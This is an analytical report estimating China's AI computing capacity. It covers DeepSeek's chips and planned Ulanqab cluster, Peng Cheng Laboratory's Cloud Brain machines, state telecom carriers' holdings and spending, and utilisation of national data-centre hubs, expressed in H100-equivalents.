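A small stock of chips limits DeepSeek more in inference than in training. A training run ends after a couple of months, but serving a model takes computing power for as long as people use it, and the amount grows with the number of users. When DeepSeek released V4, it warned that it would have trouble serving enough requests until Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived in the second half of the year.

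DeepSeek has responded partly by reducing the hardware each request needs. While a model writes an answer, it keeps data on every earlier token in memory and rereads that data for each new token. In a conversation of a million tokens, V4 stores only about 2% as much data as a common older design, because it compresses many tokens into one entry. Each chip therefore reads less data and can serve more users at once. This helps DeepSeek on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

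By December 2026 DeepSeek was serving its V4.1-Flash model to the public on Ascend 950DTs. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) also describes the released code as the software that DeepSeek uses in production. DeepSeek did not disclose how many Ascends it was using. The best clue is still the leaked transcript that Cunningham examined, which mentions an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips. Those chips would add about 12,300 H100e if they were all 910Cs, or 6,600 to 8,300 if they were 950s.

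DeepSeek's revenue gives a rough idea of how many chips its paying customers need. Chu reports the company's own figure that each Ascend card earns 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices, or about $154,000 over a year of constant use. The Information reported in July 2026 that DeepSeek's revenue was running at nearly $500 million a year:

$500 million ÷ $154,000 ≈ 3,200 cards

The real number is certainly higher, because DeepSeek's figure describes an efficient model on busy machines, V4-Pro needs more computing for each answer, and free chatbot users bring in no revenue. But the calculation suggests that 16,000 Ascend chips could handle the paid traffic of mid-2026 several times over.

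### The planned site in Inner Mongolia

DeepSeek now plans to own far more computing power. In April 2026 it advertised for managers to build and run a data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026). In July Bloomberg reported that the site would draw about 1 gigawatt. Partial operation would start at the end of 2027 or in early 2028, according to Oladimeji (2026), which relays Bloomberg's report. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

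The most specific figure came in September, when TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cited Bloomberg's sources as saying that DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs there, only part of what the site could eventually hold. These chips would provide 66,000 to 83,000 H100e, about double the highest estimate of DeepSeek's current stock, and would bring DeepSeek close to the middle of the range for Alibaba's or Tencent's legally bought Nvidia chips. At 118 yuan an hour each, they would bring in about $25 billion a year, some 50 times DeepSeek's revenue in mid-2026, so DeepSeek either expects enormous growth or intends to give much of the computing away.

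DeepSeek can probably pay for the Huawei chips. Until 2026 it relied on the wealth of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, but in June it raised about $7.4 billion from investors, and it is seeking a similar amount in a second round. The first round alone would cover 160,000 chips at $46,000 each, including servers and buildings. Getting the chips will be harder, because the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered hundreds of thousands of them too. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", while Huawei lacks a leading AI laboratory to prove what its chips can do. They expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028.

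That forecast is more convincing for inference than for training. DeepSeek had no plan in September to train on the Ulanqab chips, so even a full delivery would help training only by freeing some Nvidia chips from serving users. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* cites two people who said that DeepSeek was helping to shape the design of future Huawei chips, and Hess's (2026) *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* describes the relationship as closer than a normal one between supplier and customer. DeepSeek is also reportedly developing its own chip. Chips designed now will take years to reach data centres in large numbers, and until then DeepSeek's training capacity depends on a stock of Nvidia chips that it cannot easily or legally enlarge inside China.

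## Clusters at state research laboratories

Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen has disclosed more about its machines than ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent, but its chip holdings are much smaller than theirs. Its newest cluster, Cloud Brain III, began trial operation in October 2026 with about 10,000 H100e and should reach about 16,000 when complete. DeepSeek, by far the smallest of the four private firms, probably has more than the roughly 10,000 H100e now running there.

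| Machine | Chips | Stated capacity | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain II | 4,096 Ascend 910s | 1,000 PFLOPS, 16-bit | 1,060 | In operation since October 2020 |
| Cloud Brain III, first part | Probably about 13,000 Ascend 910Cs | 10,000 PFLOPS, probably 16-bit | 10,100 (5,050 if 8-bit) | In trial operation since October 2026 |
| Cloud Brain III, complete | Probably about 21,000 Ascend 910Cs | 16,000 PFLOPS, probably 16-bit | 16,200 (8,100 if 8-bit) | Under construction |

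### Cloud Brain II

Huawei and the laboratory launched the first phase of Cloud Brain II around the end of 2019. Shine's *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI* put Cloud Brain's capacity at 100 PFLOPS at the time and reported a plan to reach 1,000 PFLOPS (1 EFLOPS) the following year. The laboratory kept to that plan, and the full machine began trial operation in October 2020 with 4,096 AI processors and a theoretical speed of 1 EFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic and 2 EFLOPS in 8-bit, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Pengcheng Cloud Brain II tops rankings* (2020).

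Another source makes it possible to check the total. The laboratory's director, Gao Wen, gave the speed of each chip in slides from about 2021, *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System of the Peng Cheng Cloud Brain*. The chip is Huawei's Ascend 910, an ancestor of the 910B and 910C, and it performs 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

4,096 × 256 trillion ≈ 1.05 EFLOPS ≈ 1,060 H100e

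The stated total matches the chip count multiplied by the speed per chip, which is unusual for reported figures on Chinese AI compute. The machine was modest. The 2021 A100 cluster at High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent hedge fund, had about three times as much theoretical capacity.

The Ascend 910 did well in some early tests. Gao's slides include June 2021 results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how quickly a system can train standard models. A group of 1,024 Ascend 910s trained ResNet-50, a small image-recognition model, in 0.65 minutes, while 1,024 Nvidia A100s took 0.58 minutes. The A100's rated speed is 22% higher, but it was only 12% faster in this test. On BERT, an early language model, 256 Ascends finished in 2.69 minutes, compared with 3.36 minutes for Nvidia's A100s, but the Nvidia result came from an earlier round of the benchmark and used older software. Both models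 are tiny by today's standards and fit on a single chip, so the tests provide little evidence of how well Ascends can share a model too large for one chip.

### Training runs on the early Ascends

The best-known model trained on Cloud Brain II is PanGu-α, a Chinese language model with 200 billion parameters. *PanGu-α* (2021) reports that the developers began training on 2,048 Ascend 910s, half the machine, and switched to 1,024 partway through because they wanted the other chips for different experiments. The model was still improving when training ended, and the developers considered it under-trained.

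PanGu-α's training run started on a cluster with the computing power of about 530 H100s. DeepSeek later trained V3 on the same number of chips as PanGu-α, but its H800s provided nearly four times as much computing power.

A second run from this period also used Ascend 910s. *CodeGeeX* (2023) describes training a code-writing model on 1,536 of them for two months. If those chips belonged to Cloud Brain II, the run took up more than a third of the machine. It used about 2.2 million chip-hours, or roughly 580,000 H100-hours on paper, a fifth of what DeepSeek reported for V3. CodeGeeX has only 13 billion parameters, but the developers still had to split each copy over eight chips. Training used about 27 of the 32 gigabytes of memory on each chip.

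The CodeGeeX team used MindSpore, Huawei's framework for building and training models, and ran into many engineering problems that users of Nvidia's more mature software would probably have avoided. They rewrote parts of the calculation, combining several small steps into one so that the chips spent less time moving data.

Cloud Brain II is now too small for the largest models. At the efficiency Cunningham assumes for Meituan's run on domestic chips, all 4,096 of its chips would need 16 months to two and a half years to perform the same 10²⁵ operations. The laboratory no longer has the largest documented run even among state bodies. China Telecom trained its TeleChat2 family on up to 8,000 newer Ascend chips, according to the *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025).

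The laboratory also has to share the machine with outsiders. Gao's slides describe a programming contest in which more than 5,000 participants could use over 80 PFLOPS, about 8% of the machine's total. They also describe a plan for city governments to store official data at the laboratory. Companies and researchers would test their programs on sample data, submit them to run on the real records, and receive only results the managers had approved. Such work gives a city a reason to want a machine under public control, even if a private cloud is larger.

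### Cloud Brain III

In November 2023 Gao announced that Cloud Brain III would use the Ascend 910C and have up to 16,000 PFLOPS. He expected it to be the world's largest AI computing platform, according to Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023). 睿思网's *“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026) reports that 10,000 PFLOPS of domestic computing power had entered trial operation by mid-October 2026 and that construction would continue while researchers used the machine. 睿思网 is a small infrastructure publisher on a financial portal, so this is weaker evidence than the figures for Cloud Brain II.

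Cailian Press's *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首* (2026) still gave Cloud Brain III's planned total as 16,000 PFLOPS in June 2026. By then the project aimed more narrowly to be China's largest single scientific facility for research on models with a trillion parameters. Epoch AI's October 2026 projection for the capacity of the Nusajaya campus in Johor is 36 times that of a finished Cloud Brain III.

Neither of the 2026 reports gives the number format or the chip, but there are good reasons to assume 16-bit arithmetic. The laboratory's headline figure for Cloud Brain II used that format. According to a list of chip specifications from Tom's Hardware, the only 8-bit format that the 910C supports is for whole numbers, and engineers normally count those calculations in "operations" rather than "FLOPS" (floating-point operations per second). The laboratory may have switched to the newer Ascend 950, but it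 set the target of 16,000 PFLOPS when it planned to use the 910C, and a change of format would probably have changed the number.

If the chips are 910Cs, dividing the machine's computing speed by each chip's 16-bit speed of about 0.76 PFLOPS gives 13,000 chips now and 21,000 in the complete machine. These counts are inferred, and the laboratory may have bought more chips than it has installed.

ByteDance probably has between 90,000 and 220,000 H100e of legally bought Nvidia chips in mainland China. The running part of Cloud Brain III equals 5 to 11% of that, and the complete machine would equal 7 to 18%. These percentages overstate the laboratory's relative size because they leave out everything ByteDance rents abroad and all its Chinese chips. DeepSeek is closer in size to Cloud Brain III. SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's Nvidia Hopper chips comes to 24,500 H100e, or 14,500 without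 the disputed H100s, and a finished Cloud Brain III would fall within that range. DeepSeek's planned cluster in Inner Mongolia would be four to five times as large as Cloud Brain III.

The laboratory is much better placed for a single training run than these totals suggest. At the efficiency Cunningham assumes for Meituan, the part of Cloud Brain III already running could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in two to three months. ByteDance has to use most of its chips to serve its users, but Peng Cheng has no product of that size, so it could give most of Cloud Brain III to one model if it were willing to make its other researchers wait. It is less clear whether Peng Cheng could keep 13,000 Ascends working together for that long. Meituan's run is encouraging evidence, but it was the work of a different team.

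Cloud Brain III's best-publicised result is for storage speed, which has little to do with its chips. In June 2026 it came first in IO500, a ranking of how quickly large computers read and write stored data, with a score of 603,334. Cloud Brain II had led the same ranking in 2020 with 7,044. Fast storage helps during training because operators regularly save a copy of the unfinished model and must reload it after a breakdown. But the ranking does not measure AI compute, and the score rose 86-fold between the two machines while the planned arithmetic speed rose about 15-fold.

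### China Computing NET

Cloud Brain III will be one of the core nodes of China Computing NET, a project led by Peng Cheng Laboratory to link computing centres in different cities. The network is meant to let researchers submit jobs without owning a machine, and to run each job wherever suitable chips are free. China Computing NET is separate from the government platform that monitors and schedules computing power across the country, although the two have similar aims.

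Joining such a network does not change who owns the chips, so adding up the capacity of all its nodes would greatly overstate what Peng Cheng itself holds. The links between cities are too slow to make larger training runs practical, so the network is more useful for smaller jobs that fit inside one centre.

The complete Cloud Brain III would equal only 0.9% of China's official intelligent computing capacity in March 2026, if both figures are in 16-bit arithmetic.

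Peng Cheng has probably mattered more as a designer and early customer of Ascend clusters than as an owner. In July 2026 the laboratory, Huawei, Peking University, Tsinghua University and others won a first prize in China's national awards for scientific and technological progress for the Cloud Brain II project. Shenzhen Special Zone Daily's *国产智算系统研制取得重大创新* (2026) reports that the project guided the construction of 25 computing centres in Beijing, Wuhan and other cities, and that companies such as the speech-technology firm iFlytek and the carrier China Mobile later built more than ten Ascend clusters, each with at least 10,000 chips.

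Together, those clusters would have at least 100,000 chips, about five times as many as a finished Cloud Brain III probably will. They belong to the companies that built them, so they don't add to the laboratory's holding. The newspaper also claims that the project supported the training and use of more than half of China's large models, but this is hard to assess. "Support" could mean anything from supplying chips to sharing software, and Hugging Face found hardly any documented training on Ascends among the most popular models. The newspaper may also have overstated the project's influence, since it was a local paper celebrating a local laboratory's prize.

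### Computing that laboratories borrow

The chips a laboratory owns can be a poor guide to what its researchers use. Some institutes use private companies' clouds, as the Chinese Academy of Sciences uses Alibaba's. Others use machines that governments or state-linked companies have opened to many users. Similarly, ByteDance's purchases in China are a poor guide to what it uses abroad.

The largest such machine is the Sugon 8000, which went into service in July 2026 with 100,000 Chinese AI chips. Its maker, Sugon, is a supercomputer company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Researchers use it through the National Supercomputing Internet, an online service that sells computing time and software from many centres. Xinhua's *我国全国产十万卡AI超集群落成* (2026) reports that the machine can handle the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use for precise simulations and the 8-bit arithmetic common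 in AI.

The chip count gives only a rough H100e figure, because the machine's chip is unidentified and Chinese AI chips vary widely in speed. If each chip were as fast as T-Head's Zhenwu 810E, the cluster would have 15,000 H100e, about the same as a finished Cloud Brain III. If each matched Huawei's Ascend 910C, it would have 77,000. The lower figure is more plausible, because Huawei is the only Chinese company known to have sold close to 100,000 chips of the 910C's class, and its own systems compete with Sugon's.

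Demand was high from the start. The cluster was full within its first week and handled more than 150,000 jobs a day on average, according to 赵 (2026), in *“需求爆炸”！2026世界人工智能大会传出重要信号*. That makes it possible to estimate the size of a typical job. If all the chips were busy around the clock, the average job used at most:

100,000 chips × 24 hours ÷ 150,000 jobs = 16 chip-hours

Training CodeGeeX took 2.2 million chip-hours, about 140,000 times as much as the average job on the cluster. A few jobs could still be very large, and Zhao (赵) mentions work on the scale of 10,000 chips. Such a run would occupy a tenth of the cluster while it lasted, but nearly all the other jobs must be small for the average to be so low.

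Research institutes often need to run only small jobs. 赵 describes an AI doctor for patients with high blood pressure, which the Zhongyuan AI Industry Technology Research Institute in Henan developed with Chinese hospitals. The institute used computing from the National Supercomputing Internet to fine-tune the main model on medical literature and clinical data. Fine-tuning adjusts an already trained model and usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it. An institute that does this a few times a year would waste money by buying its own cluster.

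Laboratories with larger needs may get machines built for them. Sugon has begun work on a second system of 100,000 Chinese chips with the AI for Science Institute, a research body in Beijing. Xinhua describes a strategic partnership to develop and build the system, which leaves open who will own it and how much of it the institute can use. If the institute gets control of the whole system, it could hold more AI compute than Peng Cheng.

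State laboratories may also be able to get computing power from city governments. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025) reported that the city's public AI platform had passed 10,000 PFLOPS in March 2025, 19 months before the running part of Cloud Brain III reached the same stated capacity. The city intended the platform for developers of models with a trillion parameters. State laboratories in Beijing could be among its users, but it also serves companies, so its capacity shouldn't be counted as belonging to the laboratories.

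DIGITIMES Asia's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster* describes a Shenzhen cluster that came online in March 2026, when its operator added 11,000 PFLOPS to an existing 3,000. It is very probably a different machine from Cloud Brain III, since their dates and capacities don't match, though the two are easy to confuse.

The Shenzhen cluster also shows why the number format matters. DIGITIMES Asia describes it as having 10,000 chips, which would mean 1.4 PFLOPS per chip. That is almost twice the 16-bit speed of an Ascend 910C but close to its estimated 8-bit speed, so the operator may have counted in 8-bit arithmetic. The cluster may instead have about 18,000 chips, because the Chinese term for a "10,000-chip cluster" covers any cluster of 10,000 or more. The first explanation gives about 7,000 H100e and the second about 14,000.

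### Other laboratories and the US Entity List

State laboratories together hold at least as many chips as Peng Cheng does. Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI and Zhejiang Laboratory also do government-backed AI research and may also own chips. State laboratories would need between five and six complete Cloud Brain IIIs to match even the low estimate of ByteDance's legally bought Nvidia chips in mainland China.

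US restrictions make it harder for some of these institutions to buy foreign chips. Suppliers need a licence to sell American goods or technology to foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Huawei and Sugon have been on the list since 2019, and the department added the Beijing Academy of AI in March 2025. By then, general export rules already kept the A100 and H100 from every buyer in mainland China, so the listing mostly affected the academy's access to software, technical support and less powerful hardware. The academy could still keep the Nvidia chips it already owned and buy Chinese ones.

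## National computing hubs and state telecom carriers

The state telecom carriers hold far more AI compute than the state laboratories. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom together have roughly 230,000 H100 equivalents, about 14 times as much as Peng Cheng's Cloud Brain III will have once complete. They also rent data-centre space to customers who run their own machines. Many of these sites are in the national hubs, so it is easy to assume wrongly that the state owns all the computing there.

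### East Data, West Computing

Most of China's demand for computing comes from its rich eastern cities, while the west has cheaper land, cooler air, and surplus wind and solar power. In February 2022 the central government launched "East Data, West Computing" to move some of this computing west. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) compares the programme to three earlier national projects that carry water, gas and electricity across the country.

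The programme has eight hub regions, four of which surround large population centres: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area around Guangdong and Hong Kong, and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four are Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou. Within the hubs, the government has designated ten clusters where it wants construction concentrated.

The central government pays for part of the construction from its budget and from very long-term bonds. Carriers, local governments and private companies fund much of the rest. By June 2024, direct investment in the hubs had reached 43.5 billion yuan, and officials said it had led to more than 200 billion yuan of investment in total.

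The government can also steer data centre construction through energy permits. In an article that ChinaTalk summarised in early 2025, the Chinese technology site TMTPost reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, had stopped approving energy quotas for new data centres but might make an exception for projects that used Huawei chips and were in one of the eight hubs.

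Energy policy has since become a reason to build more data centres. According to Ma's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026), the energy plan for 2026 to 2030 treats computing as a new source of demand for power that would otherwise be wasted. The largest data-centre clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which both have more wind and solar power than the grid can absorb.

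City governments build on a smaller scale. They typically invite bids for a computing centre, often based on Ascend chips, and hope to rent it out. Caijing counted at least 30 such tenders between January and mid-October 2024, worth at least 27.5 billion yuan in total, or a little under 1 billion each on average. It put the 2024 computing plans of China Mobile and China Telecom at 84.5 billion yuan, and the 2024 capital spending of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at more than 130 billion. The local projects were therefore about 11% of all three amounts combined. That share is very rough because the local count was incomplete and the private total left out ByteDance and Huawei.

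### Private firms in the hubs

CGTN reported that the eight hubs had more than 80% of China's 1.88 million PFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by the end of March 2026. That is at least 1.5 million H100e. The share had hardly changed since the previous summer, when the hubs had 620,000 of 780,000 PFLOPS, or 79%, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). A high share is to be expected because the hubs include the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, where most of the large technology firms are.

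The 80% figure counts chips by location, regardless of who owns them. Hanso lists Alibaba as an investor in the Zhangjiakou cluster, north-west of Beijing, and ByteDance as an investor in the Wuhu cluster in Anhui province. Any AI chips that these private firms run there count towards the hub total, just as a state carrier's do. Tencent has invested in Ningxia and Guizhou, and Amazon's cloud business has also invested in Ningxia.

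Inner Mongolia had 277 EFLOPS of state and private computing capacity combined in May 2026, about 17% of the national total, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026). The region plans to invest 731 billion yuan in computing, and projects already in operation account for 7.46% of that, or about 55 billion yuan. DeepSeek, a private company, plans a 1-gigawatt site in the region, at Ulanqab, which would greatly increase the hub's official capacity if built.

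The national dispatch platform is also a poor measure of state ownership, because owners that connect their machines to it still own them. It had connected 1.37 million PFLOPS by March 2026. China Telecom's own scheduling platform, Xirang, works in a similar way, and its ownership split is public. In mid-2026 Xirang covered 118.8 EFLOPS, of which China Telecom owned 70.8 and partners owned the other 48, or 40%. There is no reason to expect the same split on the national platform.

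### What the carriers have

| Carrier | Annual results for 2025, EFLOPS | Mid-2026, EFLOPS | Mid-2026, H100e | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 92.5 | 112.7 | 114,000 | Own and leased |
| China Telecom | 46 | 70.8 | 71,600 | Own |
| China Telecom, with partners | 91 | 118.8 | 120,000 | Own and partners' |
| China Unicom | 45 | Over 45 | 45,500 | Not specified |

China Mobile's earlier figure comes from the company itself, and its later one from 张 (2026), *中国移动上半年营运收入同比下降1.1%，算力业务成增长引擎，AIDC收入大增486%*. Both are for 16-bit arithmetic. The other two carriers' figures very probably use the same format, and the H100e column assumes this. Ning (2026), *China’s Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power*, reports that China Mobile's 92.5 EFLOPS included leased machines, but there is no public breakdown. The mid-2026 total probably includes leased machines too, in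 which case China Mobile itself owns less than 114,000 H100e.

China Telecom is the only one of the three state carriers that separates its own capacity from its partners'. Its sustainability report (China Telecom, 2025) listed 46 EFLOPS of its own and a combined total of 91 EFLOPS "self-owned and accessed". According to figures from the Chinese business news site 每经网, its own capacity had grown by 54% by mid-2026, while its partners' had grown by 7%. Headlines that use the combined figure make China Telecom look larger than China Mobile, but most of the difference comes from chips that China Telecom doesn't own.

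China Unicom's figure hardly changed, from 45 EFLOPS in Ning's report in March to "over 45" in 新华网's *中国联通上半年营业收入2014亿元* (2026) in August. The company may have repeated a round number.

Adding China Mobile's total, China Telecom's own capacity and China Unicom's total gives:

112.7 + 70.8 + 45 = 228.5 EFLOPS ≈ 231,000 H100e

The national total at the same date was 2,185 EFLOPS, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The carriers therefore had about 10% of it, or 13% with China Telecom's partners included. SemiAnalysis found that they own about a third of the country's data-centre capacity, measured in power, so their share of the buildings is evidently much larger than their share of the AI chips.

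The power capacity of the carriers' sites supports the same conclusion. 中财网 reports that China Telecom's AI data centres can supply nearly 8 gigawatts. At the 1.5 kilowatts per H100 used earlier for the national stock, the carrier's own 71,600 H100e would need about 0.1 gigawatts. Ascend chips need more power for the same work, but even at four times as much, they would use less than half a gigawatt. Customers' machines, ordinary servers and empty space must account for nearly all the rest. China Mobile has more than 7 gigawatts under contract. SemiAnalysis assigns a third of national capacity to all three carriers, and these two carriers' figures add up to almost twice that amount, so they probably include unfinished sites.

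ByteDance's legally bought Nvidia chips in mainland China total between 90,000 and 220,000 H100e, so this private firm alone may have nearly as much computing power as all three carriers combined, not counting anything it rents abroad.

### Spending on computing

The carriers are shrinking their total budgets while moving money from mobile networks to computing.

| Carrier | Capital spending in 2025, billion yuan | Plan for 2026, billion yuan | Part of the 2026 plan for computing, billion yuan | Spent in January–June 2026, billion yuan |
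|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 151 | 136.6 | 37.8 | 61 |
| China Telecom | 80.4 | 73 | About 26 | 32.4 |
| China Unicom | 54.2 | About 50 | More than 17.5 | 24.1 |

The annual figures come from Ning, Caixin's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026), and China Unicom's annual results (2026). China Telecom's computing budget is based on a 35% share that 中财网 takes from a broker's report. The first-half figures come from Yicai's *China Mobile’s First-Half Profit Falls 6.3%*, China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026), and China Unicom's half-year results (2026).

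The carriers' computing budgets for 2026 total about 81 billion yuan. Tencent alone reported capital spending of 84.7 billion yuan for the first half of 2026. Both figures cover more than AI chips. On present plans, the carriers will lose ground to the large private firms, at least in spending.

China Mobile's 2026 computing budget is 62% larger than its computing spending in 2025, and China Telecom's is 26% larger. Caijing reported higher figures for their 2024 plans, 47.5 and 37 billion yuan respectively, but these probably covered a broader category of spending.

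China Telecom's spending is large enough to explain its reported growth in computing capacity. If it spent 35% of its first-half total on computing, that was about 11 billion yuan. Its own capacity grew by about 25,000 H100e in the same period, so the spending would be roughly $66,000 per H100e, including buildings and power equipment. The Blackwell racks in ByteDance's Malaysian deal cost about $28,000 per H100e for the hardware alone. China Unicom raised its computing investment by more than 80% but reported no clear increase in capacity. The money may have gone into buildings, or into machines that were not yet running.

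### Chinese chips in the carriers' machines

No good public figure exists for the share of Chinese chips in any carrier's stock in 2025 or 2026. The evidence for China Mobile is older and covers only parts of its stock. MERICS's *Chinese telcos join rush to build AI models despite chip shortage* describes a China Mobile centre from about 2024 with nearly 4,000 AI chips, 33% of them Chinese. ChinaTalk relays a claim that the computing infrastructure China Mobile built in 2024 used 85% domestic chips, but attributes it only to "some articles". Both percentages could be right, since one covers a single site and the other a year's construction.

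Tenders are firmer evidence. China Mobile invited bids for more than 9,200 Ascend servers, which at four to eight chips each would contain about 37,000 to 74,000 chips. If these were 910Bs, they would provide the equivalent of 12,500 to 25,000 H100s, or 13 to 27% of the capacity China Mobile reported for the end of 2025. Some may have gone to its centre in Harbin, in the far north-east, which, according to Pan in *Tech war*, runs on 18,000 domestic chips. China Mobile has presumably bought more since, and in September 2026 its general manager, Chen Yangfan, said it would pursue domestic technology at every level from chips to models.

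Among the carriers, China Telecom has the best-documented training on Ascend, using up to 8,000 chips for its TeleChat2 models. If those were also 910Bs, the largest cluster had about 2,700 H100e, under 4% of what China Telecom owned in mid-2026. The run is good evidence that a state carrier can train a large model on Chinese chips, but little evidence of what other chips the company owns. China Telecom has since developed a new generation of models with what it calls "ultra-large parameter counts", but there is no comparable figure for the chips used to train them.

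The rest of the stock is mixed. Xirang supports more than 20 types of chip, although the partners may own many of the unusual ones.

### The 2-trillion-yuan plan

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres. According to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, domestic suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips. China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the sites and link them into a single network by 2028. Government bonds would pay for much of the work, and upgrades to the power grid could raise the total above 5 trillion yuan.

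The research firm Trivium China objected the next day in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), pointing out that officials had announced the same sum in January 2025, when three government bodies published guidelines for national data infrastructure. The firm also called the sum small. Spread over five years, 2 trillion yuan is about $60 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies were on course for $760 billion of capital spending in 2026.

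Trivium China is right that the sum is not new, and neither are some other parts of the plan. Hanso's account of the same period already includes the 2028 date for infrastructure covering large and medium-sized cities, and funding from long-term government bonds. The 80% domestic share and the leading role of two named carriers seem to be new.

The comparison with American spending is less fair, because it sets one Chinese programme against everything that several American companies spend and leaves out Chinese companies such as ByteDance, which alone was considering spending $70 billion in 2026. Yet the 2 trillion yuan may not be extra money. In January 2025 officials projected that the construction would lead to about that much investment in total, and such projections normally include private investment. At 400 billion yuan a year, the programme would cost five times what the three carriers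 together plan to spend on computing in 2026, so either their budgets will have to rise steeply or others will pay for most of it.

The 80% target could mean several things. If it applies to the number of AI chips, a site could have 80 Ascend 950s and 20 Nvidia H200s. The Ascends would provide 33 to 42 H100e and the H200s 20, so about a third of the site's rated computing power would still be foreign. Beijing already bars all foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, so this looser target probably covers other equipment or sites with some private funding.

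Chip supply is a more serious limit than money. The industry ministry's plan for 2026 to 2030 sets a national target of 9,800 EFLOPS by the end of 2030, according to China Daily. That is 7,600 EFLOPS more than the country had in mid-2026, or about 7.7 million H100e if the target is measured in 16-bit arithmetic. If Chinese chips supplied 80% of the increase, they would have to provide about 6.2 million H100e, nearly seven times ChinaTalk's estimate for all the AI chips Chinese companies had made by spring 2026.

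### Idle centres

A government could meet such a target and still waste much of the capacity, as some local governments did in 2023 and 2024. The studies of idle capacity measured different things, so their percentages are not comparable.

| Period | Use | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 32% | Chip-hours used, out of chip-hours available in AI computing centres |
| 2024 | Under 5% | Processor use on servers outside shared clouds |
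| First half of 2025 | 34–41% | Racks in use in three western clusters |
| Mid-2026 | 94% | China Telecom's AI compute, by its own account |
| Mid-2026 | Over 90% | China Mobile's resources, by its own account |
| Mid-2026 | Over 74% | China Unicom's resources, probably racks, by its own account |

The 32% utilisation figure is the most useful of the older ones because it concerns AI chips. TMTPost estimated that China's AI computing centres provided 1.7 billion chip-hours in the first half of 2024, of which customers used 560 million. Dividing the total by the number of hours in six months gives about 390,000 chips, of which 130,000 were in use on average.

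Pan attributes the figure of under 5% to a report on cloud computing by the State Information Centre, a government research body, and describes the machines as "privately-held servers". This probably means servers that an organisation keeps for its own use, whether that organisation is private or state-owned. The figure covers ordinary processors, not AI chips. TMTPost gives a similar number and puts normal use at 40 to 60% for public clouds and 25 to 40% for government clouds. Alibaba and Huawei have urged the government to provide more computing through clouds, which would help their own cloud businesses.

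The 34–41% figure covers the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters and comes from a Beijing telecoms association that Hanso cites. It is based on racks, the cabinets that hold servers, and a rack full of hard drives counts as used. Many western centres stored data instead of processing it, and Chinese analysts began to call the programme "East Data, West Storage".

Small sites were hard to rent out because training a large model takes thousands of chips in one place. An Lin, a research director at Alibaba Cloud, complained of "fake" 10,000-chip clusters that owners had spread over several data centres. In other cases the chips were in one building, but the operator could not make them work together on one model. Some buyers had no experience running data centres and had hoped to profit from the chip shortage. Local officials wanted construction that would help the local economy, and often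 gave little thought to who would use the data centres.

Using a mix of Chinese chips made these problems worse. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime told Pan that each domestic chip worked only with certain models, and that companies using a foreign model needed Nvidia cards. Government-backed centres had tacit orders to prefer Chinese hardware, so they often couldn't offer what customers wanted. A customer could rewrite its software for an Ascend cluster, but had little reason to do so for a few hundred chips of an unfamiliar type.

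Distance also added to the cost. A private line between east and west with a capacity of 1 gigabit per second cost about 160,000 yuan a month, and for some jobs the line accounted for 75% of the total bill. At that speed, a petabyte of data, a plausible size for a large video collection, takes about three months to transfer. Some routes were also indirect, such as the one from Qingyang, which went west to Lanzhou before heading east.

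Local governments responded by tying payment to use. Zhongwei now rewards builders only after they have found customers and installed equipment. Dezhou, a city in Shandong province, required the contractor for a 200-million-yuan centre to operate it for at least five years and earn a minimum revenue each year.

Demand has clearly grown since then. China Mobile's revenue from AI computing services rose by 130% in the first half of 2026, to 5.3 billion yuan, and China Telecom's rose by 95%. The carriers don't define their use rates of over 90%, and a chip that a customer has rented but left idle may well count as used. China Mobile's revenue allows a rough check. Its capacity averaged about 104,000 H100e over the six months, so:

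5.3 billion yuan ÷ (104,000 × 4,344 hours) ≈ 11.8 yuan ≈ $1.75 per H100e per hour

DeepSeek assumed a similar price for an H800, $2 an hour. If most of China Mobile's chips had been idle, it would have had to charge several times the market price for the rest. This makes a utilization rate near 30% unlikely, but it doesn't confirm a rate of 90%, because some of the revenue may come from software and support.

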